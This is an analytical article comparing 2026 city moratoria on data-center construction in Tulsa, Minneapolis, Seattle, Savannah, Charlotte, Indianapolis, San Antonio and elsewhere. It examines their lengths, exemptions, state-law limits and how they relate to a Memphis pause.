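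The Tulsa Flyer (2026) reported that councilors wanted pauses of very different lengths. Laura Bellis, who led the effort, asked for a year. Phil Lakin suggested 90 days, which the council could extend if the planners hadn't finished, because he worried that a longer pause would deter businesses that benefit from hyperscale data centers. Jackie Dutton said she would "support a moratorium indefinitely" if she could. Bellis settled for nine months, which she thought gave the planning office enough time to write recommendations and get them through the city's official process. The pause ends on December 31, or earlier if the council changes the zoning code first (Morgan, *Tulsa City Council votes to approve moratorium on data center construction*).

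The planners' main job was to reconsider Tulsa's 2024 decision to classify data centers as low-impact manufacturing and industry. *Oklahoma Moratoria*, a page of Bommarito's dataset, gives this as the reason for the pause. The low-impact category is for businesses that don't disturb their neighbors much, and a building with hundreds of fans may not fit it.

Tulsa's pause exempted both phases of Project Anthem, a large data center in the east of the city. The first phase was already under construction, so vested rights probably protected it anyway. The second phase still needed rezoning, and city staff had recommended against it. Councilors added the second phase to the exemption at the March 25 meeting, 2 News Oklahoma reported.

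The exemption didn't approve the second phase, which Bellis told The Frontier might move forward "depending on future approvals". But if the developer got its rezoning, it could apply for building permits immediately, while any competitor would have to wait for the pause to end.

Morgan described Anthem as the only major data center project in the pipeline in Tulsa County. The pause also didn't affect Project Clydesdale, which was already under construction in north Tulsa. It therefore seems to have stopped no known large project, and it mainly served to keep new ones from coming in under the 2024 classification.

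Councilors offered little public explanation for sparing the second phase. Lori Decter Wright came closest to giving one when she said that the city was "business-friendly" and wanted to diversify its economy in a balanced way. Some of her colleagues worried about signaling that Tulsa was "closed for business". Sparing the second phase was also arguably fair, since a developer that planned two phases together has probably spent money on the assumption that it could build both.

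The exemption was least helpful to the people Dutton spoke for. She objected that developers were putting data centers in underserved parts of the city, and said her own district and north Tulsa would suffer most. The pause exempted Clydesdale, which is in north Tulsa. New standards could still have improved Anthem's second phase, which was planned but not built, but the exemption let it proceed before the planners had written any.

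### Minneapolis makes room for downtown

In Minneapolis, Council Members Aurin Chowdhury and Jason Chavez proposed a one-year citywide pause with no exemptions. On May 21, Jamal Osman offered an amendment that cut the pause to six months and allowed data centers of up to 350,000 square feet downtown. *5.21.26 Scorecard* (Whiting, 2026), a council member's account of his own votes, reports that Chowdhury accepted the amendment and the measure passed 8-5. The main argument for an exemption was property taxes.

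In Minneapolis, a zoning moratorium takes effect once the council accepts a member's introduction of it, so developers have no time to file after the first vote, whereas those in Memphis had nine weeks. The Minneapolis council still had to hold a hearing and vote again, and it approved the pause 7-5 on June 25.

Minneapolis paused data centers of any size outside downtown. Downtown, in the area between Interstate 35W, Interstate 94, Plymouth Avenue and the Mississippi River, the pause covered only data centers larger than 350,000 square feet. That limit counted only new or expanded space, as MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council imposes six-month halt on data centers* (2026) explained. Daily Planet DC's *Minneapolis City Council approves six-month moratorium on large data centers* (2026) described the measure too narrowly, as a pause on data centers above the 350,000-square-foot limit.

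The tax argument is based on how Minneapolis sets its property tax. The city decides each year how much to collect in total and divides the bill among owners by property value. If office towers lose value, homeowners pay a larger share even when the total stays the same. Downtown property values had fallen for five years in a row through 2025.

Then the Sleep Number building, which contains a data center, sold for $235 million, about eight times its assessed value. Council Member Elizabeth Shaffer said the higher value meant $2 million in city taxes instead of $250,000. Shaffer voted against even the shortened pause. Whiting voted for it but cited the same sale as a reason to exempt downtown.

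One sale is weak evidence of how much servers would raise the prices of other buildings. In MPR News' *Minneapolis Downtown Council welcomes exemption for downtown in data center moratorium* (2026), Adam Duininck, who runs the council, a business group, said that the Sleep Number building was intended as a data center when it was built around 1980, and that a suitable building needs high ceilings and floors that can carry heavy equipment. He thought data centers would make sense in a few specific buildings, or on a floor or two of some larger towers. An ordinary tower with one floor of servers is unlikely to sell for eight times its assessed value.

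The exemption therefore mainly helped construction workers and the owners of a limited number of buildings. Homeowners would gain only if the new data centers raised downtown values enough to shift the tax burden. Duininck's better argument was that a tower might otherwise sit vacant for 10 or 20 years. He also distinguished data centers of 10 or 20 MW, which he said could use downtown's spare electricity, from hyperscale projects that need new transmission lines.

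Opponents saw the exemption as a favor to the industry. *Stopping Data Centers in Minneapolis* (2026), a newsletter from the office of a council member who wants no data centers anywhere in the city, accused corporate lobbyists of securing "significant loopholes". Supporters did lobby the council. Duininck said they had taken eight members through the Sleep Number building in two or three weeks. That doesn't make the tax argument wrong, but it helps explain why the argument focused so heavily on one unusual building.

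A developer soon tried to use the exemption. MPR News (2026) reported that in August, Legacy Investing proposed a 20 MW data center in the Star Tribune's former printing plant, next to apartment buildings in the North Loop. The North Loop Neighborhood Association told residents that the city's existing rules treated the project as a "communication exchange" and required only a conditional use permit. The developer dropped its plan to buy the plant after a strong public backlash. The pause had not blocked the project, so people in downtown apartments had less protection than an industrial district elsewhere in the city.

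### The Minneapolis pause runs out

The council spent the six months arguing over how strict the permanent rules should be. City staff proposed capping each new data center at 175,000 square feet of server space, while the planning commission wanted a cap of 50,000 and a council vote on every project. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on data center regulations* (2026) reported that a committee settled on November 9 on 150,000 square feet in existing downtown buildings that also had other uses. That was less than half of what the pause had allowed downtown, although the two limits don't measure quite the same space.

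An attempt to require a council vote on each project failed 6-6 in committee, with Whiting absent. Three days later, with Whiting present and in favor, the council added the requirement and passed the ordinance 7-6, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council approves new data center limits and regulations* (2026). Chowdhury argued that case-by-case votes would let the council consider what a data center would be used for, such as AI surveillance.

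Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance. He objected that case-by-case approval would lead to "arbitrary rule making" and amount to "a de facto ban", but said he would sign the version staff first proposed. On November 20 the council failed to get the nine votes needed to override him. The pause expired the next day, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis will try again to pass data center regulations next month* (2026).

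The City of Minneapolis has scheduled a hearing on a new ordinance for December 14 and expects the council to consider it on December 17. Until then, developers can apply under the old code, even outside downtown, where the pause had blocked everything. For at least a few weeks, the members who insisted on a vote on each project have weaker protection than the committee's compromise would have given them. Memphis could face the same gap in March if its council and mayor disagree about the new rules.

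### Seattle protects the data centers it already has

Seattle reacted to inquiries from developers. In April, news broke that four companies had approached Seattle City Light, the city's electric utility, about building five large data centers. Together they would draw up to 369 MW, about a third of what the city uses on an average day, according to CoStar.

On June 9 the full Seattle City Council voted unanimously for a one-year emergency moratorium, according to its announcement, *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework*. Mayor Katie Wilson signed it two days later, and it took effect immediately.

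The City of Seattle's *An ordinance relating to land use and zoning* (2026) defines a data center as a computing facility with a capacity of more than 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA), which for a data center is roughly 20 megawatts (MW). The Seattle Times op-ed *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026) compared 20 MVA to the load of 16,000 homes. The five proposed data centers averaged 74 MW each, so the threshold was low enough to cover projects of that size while exempting smaller new facilities.

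The ordinance also covers a change of use, so a company can't avoid the pause by moving into an existing building. It also applies to a data center that is a secondary part of a larger project. But the ordinance has no rule for counting separate facilities together. A developer might try to build two 19 MVA data centers on neighboring lots, and the city would have to argue that they were really one.

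Existing data centers got the most generous treatment. Seattle has roughly 30, according to GeekWire, and the ordinance lets each expand by up to 20 MVA. That allows about 600 MVA in total, far more than the proposals that had alarmed the city, though the data centers won't add that much within a year, if ever, because they would need the space and City Light would have to supply the power. The exemption gives current operators an advantage over new competitors during the pause, since an operator with 15 MVA may expand to 35 MVA while a newcomer can't build a 21 MVA data center.

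Councilmember Eddie Lin, the main sponsor, defended the exemption by saying that these smaller facilities process data for 911 call centers, hospitals, universities and cancer research, and that the city could support them while it wrote safeguards for "mega AI data centers". The ordinance also cites previous investment in existing facilities. Lin's argument is convincing for keeping those data centers open and letting them replace equipment. It is less clear why a hospital's provider would need to add 20 MVA during a one-year pause, and the exemption doesn't require the new capacity to serve a hospital or any other public service.

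Hardly anyone at the meeting asked for exemptions. GeekWire reported that more than 50 people testified, none in favor of data centers, and that many wanted a permanent ban. Councilmember Debora Juarez said she would stop AI and data center development altogether if she could.

The Seattle Times op-ed called the moratorium "symbolic politics". That's partly fair, because neither Amazon nor Microsoft, the region's two big cloud computing companies, has a data center in Seattle. But other companies had asked about getting 369 MW of power, and Digital Realty, a large data center developer, filed plans for a site on Virginia Street 11 days before the vote.

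Whether the pause can stop Digital Realty is uncertain. The ordinance bars the city from accepting, processing or approving applications. But in Washington, as in some other states, a complete building permit application generally entitles a project to the rules in force when it was filed, so much may depend on how complete the company's paperwork was. Until June, the city's checklist for land use permits apparently didn't include a project's electrical capacity, which staff need to know to apply a 20 MVA threshold. The ordinance required staff to add it.

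Seattle's work plan calls for draft zoning rules by January 2027 and a council vote by March, about three months before the pause ends. If the mayor and council disagree, as Minneapolis's did, they will have time to try again.

### Savannah closes its warehouses to data centers

Savannah's pause followed OpenAI's July 22 announcement of a $20 billion data center campus in neighboring Effingham County, about half an hour's drive from downtown, according to the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026). The county allowed data centers by right on heavy industrial land, and OpenAI had required local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, so residents learned of the project only when the company announced it.

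The Savannah council unanimously adopted a 155-day moratorium on August 27 (The Current GA, 2026). The City of Savannah's draft on the council agenda separately prohibits data centers of 10 MW or more and the conversion of any warehouse or industrial building of 200,000 square feet or more into a data center, regardless of the data center's electrical load.

A 6 MW data center could therefore go ahead in a new building or a 150,000-square-foot warehouse, but one in a corner of a 300,000-square-foot warehouse would have to wait. The draft isn't perfectly clear here, because its list of exemptions includes all data centers below 10 MW, which a developer could cite. The city would have the stronger argument, since the draft applies the conversion rule "regardless of Electrical Capacity" in more than one place.

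A conversion clause matters because a pause that mentions only the construction of new data centers could miss a project that reuses an existing building. Such a project can skip much of the approval process because the walls, roads and utility connections are already there, and the land often has industrial zoning. The company may need only a building permit and a change-of-occupancy permit, which lets it use the building for a new purpose. Conversions can also be very fast, as xAI showed at the former Electrolux factory in Memphis.

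Savannah's draft explicitly blocks change-of-occupancy permits, so a company moving into an old factory could not avoid the pause by arguing that the building was designed for manufacturing. A company might have tried that argument under the August proposal in Memphis, which covered buildings "primarily designed" to house servers, though it probably would have failed because the company would have to redesign the interior.

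Savannah has several million square feet of vacant warehouse space, a paper mill that closed in 2025 and a 226-acre former chemical site, all of which a developer might want. Smaller operators had already looked into putting servers in empty buildings. Trip Tollison of the Savannah Economic Development Authority said that no large developer had shown interest, but within days the city's press office said that the city had been approached about a larger data center.

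According to the draft, Savannah wants to protect these buildings for industrial and commercial employers. That is sensible, since a full warehouse generally employs more people than a data center, but it is less persuasive for buildings that have long stood empty. In Minneapolis, vacant space was the main argument for allowing data centers.

The draft applies to both occupied and vacant buildings, partly to prevent companies from getting around the moratorium. If the city exempted vacant warehouses, a landlord could let its tenants' leases run out and then offer the empty building to a data center company. The draft also lists safety concerns, such as whether an old warehouse's structure and sprinklers are adequate for the new equipment.

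Savannah also addressed the problem that Seattle left open. It counts data centers as one if they are within 1,000 feet of each other or share a substation, cooling system or owner. Two 6 MW facilities on neighboring lots would total 12 MW and fall under the pause. This applies even if unrelated companies own them, which seems unfair to whichever company applies second.

Small operators benefit most from the 10 MW threshold. The Current GA reported that the city had accepted a permit for a data center of less than 25,000 square feet and that another was pending. The draft also exempts telecommunications facilities regulated under state law. Read literally, the Memphis proposal might have covered them.

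Under the draft, a developer can normally claim vested rights only if it already has a permit and has spent substantial money in reliance on it. The owner of an occupied warehouse can also qualify with similar spending and either a signed contract for the conversion or an agreement to end a tenant's lease. This makes some sense, because a landlord who has paid a tenant to leave has given up rent. But the owner of an empty warehouse who signed the same kind of contract and spent the same amount can't qualify without a permit.

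Other developers can ask the city manager for an exception, but hardly any could qualify, because they would have to prove, among other things, that the pause deprives their property of all economically viable use. The owner of a warehouse, for example, can still store goods in it. The provision is probably there mainly to help defend the ordinance in court, since it lets a landowner with an extreme case seek relief from the city before suing.

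If the mayor signed the ordinance on the day of the vote, the pause runs until January 29, 2027. The council may extend it once, by up to 60 days, only if it finds that the city's study is unfinished and the pause is still necessary.

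## How long the pauses in Charlotte, Indianapolis and San Antonio could last

Charlotte, North Carolina, did not have Savannah's cap on extensions, and in October it extended a 150-day pause by more than 11 months. Indianapolis chose a long pause from the start. San Antonio considered a pause, which Texas law would have limited to 180 days. In Charlotte and San Antonio, state law and the number of council members willing to support a pause mattered at least as much as the time officials needed to write rules.

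### Charlotte goes from a tie to a unanimous vote

In late April 2026, Charlotte Council Member Dimple Ajmera moved to hold a public hearing on data centers, which the council had to hold before voting on a pause. The council split 5-5 with one member absent. Mayor Vi Lyles, who votes only to break ties, voted no because she wanted to see research first. Government Technology's *Charlotte, N.C., Mayor's Vote Chills Data Center Moratorium* reported that the city had no rules specific to data centers and allowed them in several zoning districts without city approval.

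Most opponents objected to the timing. Ed Driggs thought a halt was "the right thing" but said the council didn't know which projects were in the pipeline. Kimberly Owens said a moratorium "really sends a message" and that she didn't know enough about the issue to send one. She also thought that pushing data centers elsewhere might be riskier for residents than choosing good sites for them.

The council unanimously adopted the 150-day pause about six weeks later, on June 8. By then staff had briefed the council and one of its committees once each, which partly answered the complaint about missing information. Public opposition had also grown, especially to a proposed data center near Reedy Creek Nature Preserve in east Charlotte, according to Inside Towers' *Charlotte Imposes 150-Day Moratorium on Data Centers*. American Tower Corporation wanted to build up to 40,000 square feet there. The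 Minneapolis pause would have allowed a building almost nine times that size downtown, so opponents in Charlotte probably objected more to the location than to the size.

The Charlotte Ledger's *Data center pause highlights growth debate* (2026) reported that the pause was believed to be the first citywide moratorium on new development in Charlotte's modern history. Leading figures in local real estate and planning weren't sure whether it meant the council had become more skeptical of growth in general.

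### What the first 150 days produced

Charlotte divided its pause into two 75-day phases, according to the city's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Staff would study data centers and other cities' rules until August 22. They would then propose any changes to the city code, and the council would hold a hearing and vote by November 5. In early August, the city's *City Outlines Data Center Engagement Opportunities for Community* (2026) still said the council could act near that date.

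The study phase went roughly as planned. Charlotte held a focus group and six public sessions, set up a task force to recommend policies, and worked with the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organization, on a report about data centers. The report outlines their known effects and how other local governments are responding, and includes some assessment of environmental impacts specific to Charlotte. It doesn't directly recommend changes to the city's rules.

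When the council adopted the pause, Council Member Victoria Watlington had said, "When we can agree on the facts, then we can talk about good policy," according to WFAE's *Charlotte City Council approves 150-day data center moratorium* (2026). The institute's report helped establish the facts, but the city still had to turn them into an ordinance. On September 28, a little over a month into the second phase, the city said it needed more time to examine the research, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council eyes data center moratorium extension* (2026).

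Turner (2026) reported in *Ahead of data center vote, City Council hears from residents* that at a hearing on October 12, residents asked the Charlotte council to extend the pause and workers asked the council to lift it. On October 26, the council voted unanimously to extend the pause to no later than October 18, 2027. Owens, who had voted against even a hearing in April, said the council had no other option, according to Turner (2026) in *Charlotte extends its data center moratorium for 11 months*.

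WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council votes to extend pause on new data center developments* (2026) reported that members were waiting on several things before making permanent changes, mainly action by the state. The city can't control when the state acts, so the new end date is less reliable than it looks. The city also plans to hire a consultant to work on detailed requirements and policy language, which suggests that drafting had not gone far by October. If the pause runs to its latest end date, it will last 497 days, more than three times the original term.

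### What North Carolina requires of a pause

North Carolina sets no maximum number of days for a moratorium. The North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 160D-107. Moratoria* requires the length to be "reasonable in light of the specific conditions" behind the pause, and no longer than the government needs to resolve them. When a council adopts a pause, it must explain the problem, the alternatives it considered and why they were inadequate. It must also list the approvals it is suspending, set and justify an end date, and give a schedule of what it will do in the meantime.

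The notice rules encourage very short pauses. A council that wants a pause of 60 days or less need only publish notice of its hearing a week ahead, while a longer pause requires the standard procedure, with two published notices. Durham adopted a 60-day pause, according to Axios' *City of Charlotte bans new data center construction for 150 days*. Chatham County adopted a one-year pause.

Extensions have to meet a stricter test. The government must have taken "all reasonable and feasible steps" that it promised in the original ordinance, and it must point to new facts or conditions that justify more time. A developer could argue that Charlotte promised code changes by November and didn't propose any, and that needing longer to read a report isn't a new fact. The city could answer that it had promised only changes that proved necessary, and that the report itself was new. The city's position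 is probably defensible, but weaker than it was in June. The whole pause could also last well beyond one year, after which the Supreme Court suggested that courts should become more skeptical.

Anyone harmed by a moratorium can ask a court to block it, and the courts must hear such cases quickly. The local government has to prove that it followed the required procedure. The developer suing Chatham County claims that state law doesn't authorize moratoriums on new zoning regulations at all. That claim will be hard to reconcile with the statute, which allows moratoriums on "any development approval required by law" and makes an exception only for rules on residential uses.

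State law also limits the effect of a longer pause by exempting projects that have a valid building permit or on which the developer has already spent substantial money in good-faith reliance on an earlier approval. Axios reported that this protects the first phase of the PowerHouse Charlotte campus.

Even a developer without a permit may be able to build under the old rules. North Carolina's "permit choice" rule lets an applicant choose which version of the rules applies if they change while the application is pending. According to UNC School of Government's *Hit the Pause Button*, a moratorium doesn't take away that choice. A developer who filed a complete application in Charlotte on June 1 might wait until October 2027 for the city to process it, and then build under the code that was in force when it applied. The extension would add 11 months to that developer's wait.

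### Indianapolis settles the length in one vote

On August 10 the Indianapolis City-County Council voted 23-1 to stop new data centers through the end of 2027. That is 508 days, 11 more than Charlotte's pause could last with its extension. The Metropolitan Development Commission, a nine-member board that approves changes to zoning regulations, also had to approve the moratorium and expected to vote on August 19. Approval was likely because Mayor Joe Hogsett, who appoints five of the commission's members, supported the pause.

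Mirror Indy (2026) reported that Council President Maggie Lewis wanted time to fine-tune regulations already proposed in Indianapolis. They would restrict noise and require developers to submit plans for managing water and for electrical capacity. Critics said the proposals failed to address health and environmental concerns.

The critics have a point about the plans, because requiring a developer to submit a water plan limits water use only if the city also sets a standard and can reject plans that miss it. Noise limits are more direct, but they don't reduce generator exhaust. Adding enforceable standards for water use and exhaust would be a good reason for Indianapolis to pause for 16 months, but fine-tuning the existing proposals shouldn't take that long.

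Michael-Paul Hart, a Republican who wanted clear development standards instead, cast the only vote against the pause. He argued that with standards in place, the city could still choose stricter commitments, the pledges developers make to win community support. But the standards weren't ready to pass, which weakens his argument, because without a pause developers could have kept applying before the standards took effect.

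The pause also came too late to stop the three projects that had caused much of the opposition. The development commission had already approved all of them despite intense pushback from residents. They are a $500 million Metrobloks data center in Martindale Brightwood, a Sabey campus in Decatur Township about the size of 18 football fields, and a $2 billion DC Blox campus at a former Ford plant. DC Blox also sued Nashville over its moratorium. A longer pause would not protect residents near those sites, although better rules could prevent similar projects later.

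### How Texas makes a pause slow and short

San Antonio could not have adopted the same pause as Indianapolis. The City of San Antonio's *City Council Discusses Moratorium on Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that Texas's procedure for imposing a moratorium takes about three months. A city may then stop issuing building permits for 90 days and extend the pause to a total of 180 days.

Texas law, as amended in 2025, builds several waiting periods into the procedure. A city must give 30 days' notice of a hearing and hold two hearings at least 30 days apart. The council must begin considering the ordinance within 12 days of the second hearing and give it two readings at least 28 days apart. Three-fourths of all council members must vote for it on the final reading.

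Suppose a city publishes notice on September 1. It can hold its first hearing on October 1 and its second on October 31. If it gives the ordinance a first reading on October 31 as well, it can adopt the pause on November 28, 88 days after the notice. The pause would expire on February 26 unless the council held another hearing and extended it. To extend the pause, the council must describe its progress and summarize evidence that it will solve the problem within the extra time.

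Before September 2025, a Texas city could act much faster. The old law, quoted in the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2559*, let a city temporarily stop accepting applications while it debated the longer pause, starting on the fifth business day after it published notice. The bill removed that temporary freeze, lengthened the minimum gap between readings from four days to 28 and added the three-fourths requirement. It passed the House 127-17 and the Senate 26-5.

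Losing the temporary freeze probably hurts cities more than the 180-day cap does. A pause can't delay a zoning application filed before it takes effect, so developers can file during the months of hearings. Fort Worth began the process on August 11, but its pause would not take effect until February 16 and would end on May 17, according to KERA News' *Data center moratorium takes first steps after Fort Worth City Council's unanimous* (2026). The city would spend more than twice as long adopting the pause as enforcing it. Caleb Roberts, head of the environmental group Downwinders at Risk, worried that developers would try to push applications through in the meantime.

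A Texas city also has to wait two years after a pause expires before adopting another that addresses the same harm, type of property or area.

The law's limits cover pauses on residential and commercial property, and its definition of commercial property excludes heavy industrial land. A city could therefore argue that a pause confined to heavy industrial districts may last longer than 180 days. But officials in San Antonio and Fort Worth have treated 180 days as the maximum for data centers.

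### San Antonio writes rules instead

Councilman Ric Galvan, whose west-side district already has 11 data centers, proposed the San Antonio pause on August 7 with two colleagues. The pause would have stopped the city from accepting applications for site plans and permits, and from issuing site permits, according to the City of San Antonio's *D6 Councilmember Calls for Temporary Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2026).

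When the council discussed the proposal on August 25, staff recommended against it and suggested zoning changes instead. Deceleration's *Data Center Moratorium Proposal Squeaks Forward in San Antonio* (2026) counted four members in favor, four against and three undecided, including Mayor Gina Ortiz Jones. Even if all three undecided members had supported the proposal, it would have been two votes short of the nine needed for a three-fourths majority of the 11-member council.

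Opponents of the pause talked mostly about jobs. Councilwoman Misty Spears said that one large data center can create 4,800 construction jobs, San Antonio Current reported. A union representing electricians told the city that one project could employ 200 to 600 of its workers for several years, according to the San Antonio Report (2026). Both figures may be right, since electricians are only part of a construction crew, but they are little guide to employment after the building opens. The jobs argument is also weaker against a six-month pause than against a ban, unless developers take their projects elsewhere.

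Timing was a better reason for San Antonio to skip the pause. Staff estimated it could start in late December or early January at the earliest. It would also have exempted any project that had entered negotiations for utility service, and the city had at least 12. Councilwoman Phyllis Viagran said a moratorium "would just be a patch".

The council took no vote on August 25, but it went ahead with the zoning changes. Staff had first proposed allowing data centers in commercial and industrial districts if they were at least 500 feet from homes and schools. Only projects that couldn't meet the requirements would have needed a council vote. On October 29 the council voted 9-2 to require its approval for every new data center, according to *San Antonio City Council pulls the plug on by-right data centers* (CultureMap San Antonio, 2026). In *All data centers built in San Antonio now must receive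 City Council*, Koithan (2026) described the measure as the city's first significant restrictions on data centers, covering where and how companies can build them.

San Antonio therefore adopted permanent rules 65 days after the debate, sooner than the minimum of 88 days the law would have required for a temporary pause. It helped that staff had a draft by August and that the zoning change didn't need nine votes, although it got them. Galvan didn't get the pause, but he did get the case-by-case votes he ultimately wanted, a system much like the one Minneapolis's mayor vetoed in November.

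Amin Tohmaz, the city's development services director, told the council that the development code could address noise and light but couldn't regulate how much water or power a data center uses. Galvan wanted the publicly owned utilities to deal with water and power.

### What a short first term offers, and what it costs

Several other places started with about half a year or less. Lansing, Michigan, voted 7-1 for a 182-day pause that runs to January 25, 2027, three months after the AI company Deep Green withdrew a proposal for a downtown data center, according to Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium*. San Diego adopted a 45-day pause on October 27, the initial term California allows for an urgency moratorium, after a developer suggested building near Old Town (KESQ, *San Diego City Council unanimously passes moratorium on data centers*, 2026). Edmond, Oklahoma,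 voted 5-0 on November 9 to extend its pause to June 30, 2027, Greenwood reported. Prince George's County, Maryland, chose two years, but only for hyperscale projects.

A short first term is easier to pass because members can support it without deciding how long the city needs. It also makes an extension easier to pass. A no vote in Charlotte left things as they were in April, but by October it would have reopened the city to data centers under the old code while the task force was still working. Owens's change of position makes sense in that light, and Memphis may face a similar choice when its 135 days run out. But an extension isn't automatic. Minneapolis let its pause expire with no new rules in force.

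The council has a deadline, which forces staff to report their progress and gives opponents a chance to object. Indianapolis won't have to hold a second vote, so it is under less pressure to finish early.

The main problem a short pause creates for developers is uncertainty. For example, a developer paying in June for an option on land in Charlotte, meaning the right to buy it later at an agreed price, would have had good reason to keep paying because the pause was due to end on November 5. In September, staff began discussing an extension in public, and in October the council extended the pause by up to 11 months, to as late as October 2027. By then the developer would have made almost five months of payments while expecting the pause to end in November. It still couldn't plan around the new date, because the city may finish sooner or try to extend the pause again.

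A developer in Indianapolis could see in August that it probably wouldn't be able to apply until 2028, and could drop its option immediately. That is cheaper for a company willing to build elsewhere, but one that wants to be in Indianapolis has to wait the full term, even if the city could have finished its rules in half the time.

Developers have the most certainty in Texas, where they get about three months' warning in which to file zoning applications, and any pause on commercial land will end within 180 days.

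## How Memphis compared in length, trigger and scope

The 135-day pause in Memphis would have fit within even Texas's 180-day limit. The table below compares it with the August proposal and the pauses in ten other cities. It also includes three cities that already had data centers when their councils considered a pause: Cheyenne, Wyoming; Hillsboro, Oregon; and Aurora, Illinois.

| Place | Length | Trigger | Facilities covered | Exemptions | Vote or status |
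|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis, August proposal | One year (18 months in some reports) | SpaceXAI's fourth area data center | New data centers of any size, with supporting equipment | Existing data centers | Failed 6-6 |
| Memphis, October law | 135 days | Same | New data centers; any size limit unreported | Projects with permits, including Colossus 2 | 7-5; ends March 5, 2027 |
| Nashville | 133 days | One project beside the zoo | All new data centers | None reported | Unanimous; expired December 1 |
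| Knoxville | One year | No project; no zoning definition | "Large" data centers, with no figure given | None reported | Adopted; in force |
| Jackson | Six months | Projects nearby and interest in one site | New data centers | Land next to the airport | 5-2; in force |
| Tulsa | Nine months | A 2024 zoning classification | New data center construction | Both phases of Project Anthem | Unanimous; ends December 31 |
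| Minneapolis | Six months | Outdated rules; no single project reported | Any size outside downtown; over 350,000 square feet downtown | Smaller downtown projects | 7-5; expired November 21 |
| Seattle | One year | Inquiries about five large sites | Over 20 MVA (roughly 20 MW) | Expansions of up to 20 MVA | Unanimous; in force |
| Savannah | 155 days | OpenAI campus in the next county | 10 MW or more; conversions of large warehouses | Most smaller projects; telecommunications | Unanimous; in force |
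| Charlotte | 150 days, extended to as many as 497 | No specific rules; a project near a nature preserve | New data centers | Approved projects | Unanimous both times; in force |
| Indianapolis | 508 days | Three contested projects | New data centers | Those three, already approved | 23-1 in council |
| San Antonio | 180 days at most | Concern in a district with 11 data centers | New data centers | Projects negotiating utility service | No vote; council passed zoning rules instead |
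| Cheyenne | One year | Up to 70 proposed data centers | New data centers | Existing sites and those under construction | Rejected 8-1 (9-1 in one report) |
| Hillsboro | 120 days | Backlash in a city with 34 data centers | New or expanded data centers that are a site's "primary use" | Data centers that are a minor part of a site | Unanimous; first term ended November 24 |
| Aurora | 180 days, extended by 30 | Complaints about operating data centers | New or expanded data centers, and warehouses | None reported | 10-1; followed by permanent rules |

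### Length

One year is a typical length for a moratorium. *Moratorium Nation* found a length in days for 154 of the texts it analyzed. The median was 365 days and the middle half ran from 182 to 365, so at least about a quarter of the pauses must have lasted exactly one year. The adopted Memphis pause falls in the shortest quarter. If the council did reject an 18-month pause in October, that proposal was in the longest quarter.

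Other counts are similar. Deseret News reported that most of the restrictions in force in April lasted six to 12 months. Adhikari put most pauses at six to 18 months, with 12 months the most common initial term. The Memphis moratorium was also 45 days shorter than the 180-day minimum recommended by the AI Now Institute.

Short pauses may be more common than these figures suggest. *Known gaps and limitations*, a page of Bommarito's dataset, states that the data very likely omit a small rural township that adopts a 90-day pause without publicity. The data also stop in April 2026, before most of the pauses in the table.

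Twelve of the table's fifteen rows are city pauses that took effect, and their median first term is about six months, half the national figure. Only Hillsboro and Nashville had shorter first terms than Memphis, and Nashville's was just two days shorter. State law probably explains Hillsboro's choice. According to *Moratorium Nation*, Oregon sets a first term of 120 days for pauses on urban land that are justified by a "compelling need", and allows extensions of six months at a time.

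The length of a pause matters less than how much work the city has to do during it. Nashville passed permanent rules on the same night as its 133-day pause, while Memphis began its 135-day pause without a draft that a majority of the council had agreed on. Charlotte, which needed to extend its pause, is therefore a closer comparison than Nashville.

### Trigger

*Moratorium Nation* identifies four recurring triggers: missing regulations, a rush of applications, a safety incident and a change in federal policy. Missing regulations is the most common, and nearly every city in the table could cite it. The cities differed more in how far construction had gone. Knoxville had no project, Nashville had one applicant it wanted to stop, and Memphis had more than a gigawatt of computing in and around it.

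Adhikari argues that places facing an active application tend to ban data centers, while those acting early tend to choose pauses and studies. Nashville loosely fits that pattern, since it tried to take the developer's land as well as pause permits. But San Marcos, Texas, banned data centers when none were proposed inside its limits, although developers had proposed at least two just outside. Memphis doesn't fit well either, because it adopted one of the mildest pauses in the table despite having the most computing and the most complaints.

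A pause does less for Memphis than for Knoxville or Nashville, because the noise and exhaust in Memphis came from buildings that the pause couldn't apply to, some of them in another state. Knoxville can apply its new rules to every large data center it ever gets, and Nashville could at least delay the project that had angered people.

The closest match to Memphis is Aurora, a Chicago suburb with five operating data centers. The city had allowed them as warehouses, "so there was really no process," its planning director, Tracey Vacek, said in IPM News' *In data center hubs Aurora and DeKalb, two different approaches*. Noise complaints increased as larger data centers arrived and expanded. In September 2025 the council adopted a 180-day pause after dozens of complaints about noise, emissions and vibration, according to The Voice's *Aurora City Council approves six-month data center moratorium*.

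Aurora passed permanent rules the following March, when the 180 days were running out, and still extended the pause by 30 days, according to NPR Illinois' *Aurora passes some of the strongest data center regulations in Illinois* (2026). Memphis's pause is 45 days shorter than Aurora's first term. Borrowing from rules that Aurora and others have since written should save Memphis some time, but Aurora's experience suggests that an extension is more likely than not.

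In a city with large data centers, the next project may well be an expansion of an existing one. The pauses in Hillsboro and Aurora covered expansions, while Seattle exempted them up to a limit. The August text in Memphis left open whether expansions were covered, a significant gap because the city's main developer already owned land for more buildings.

### Scope on paper and in practice

The Memphis proposal set no minimum size, which was normal. Only 7.5% of the texts in *Moratorium Nation* define data centers by a size threshold. About a fifth, like the Memphis proposal, describe what the building does, and most of the rest don't define the term. The Memphis wording could also cover a telephone exchange, and the zoning code definition in the City of Charlotte's guide to its pause explicitly includes telephone switching systems.

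Hillsboro's pause excludes minor uses more precisely, applying only where a data center is a site's "primary use". The City of Hillsboro's *Land Use Moratorium Enacted on Data Centers & BESS Facilities* (2026) counts a data center as the primary use if it accounts for more than 20% of the site's floor space, construction value or electrical capacity, or more than 20 MW of that capacity.

A hospital whose servers take up 5% of its space and 10% of its power could still expand them. A stand-alone 3 MW data center would have to wait, because it is the whole site. A factory with a 500 MW connection could not add a 25 MW data center during the pause, even though the servers would use only 5% of the power. Seattle's simpler 20 MVA threshold would exempt the stand-alone data center. The Memphis proposal would have covered it, but probably not the hospital.

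A pause with a broad definition can still restrict little capacity. The Memphis pause leaves unaffected almost all of the about 1.9 GW that Epoch AI projects for SpaceXAI's sites in the area in early 2027. It covers any further building in the city, by SpaceXAI or anyone else, but no application for such building was publicly known when the council voted.

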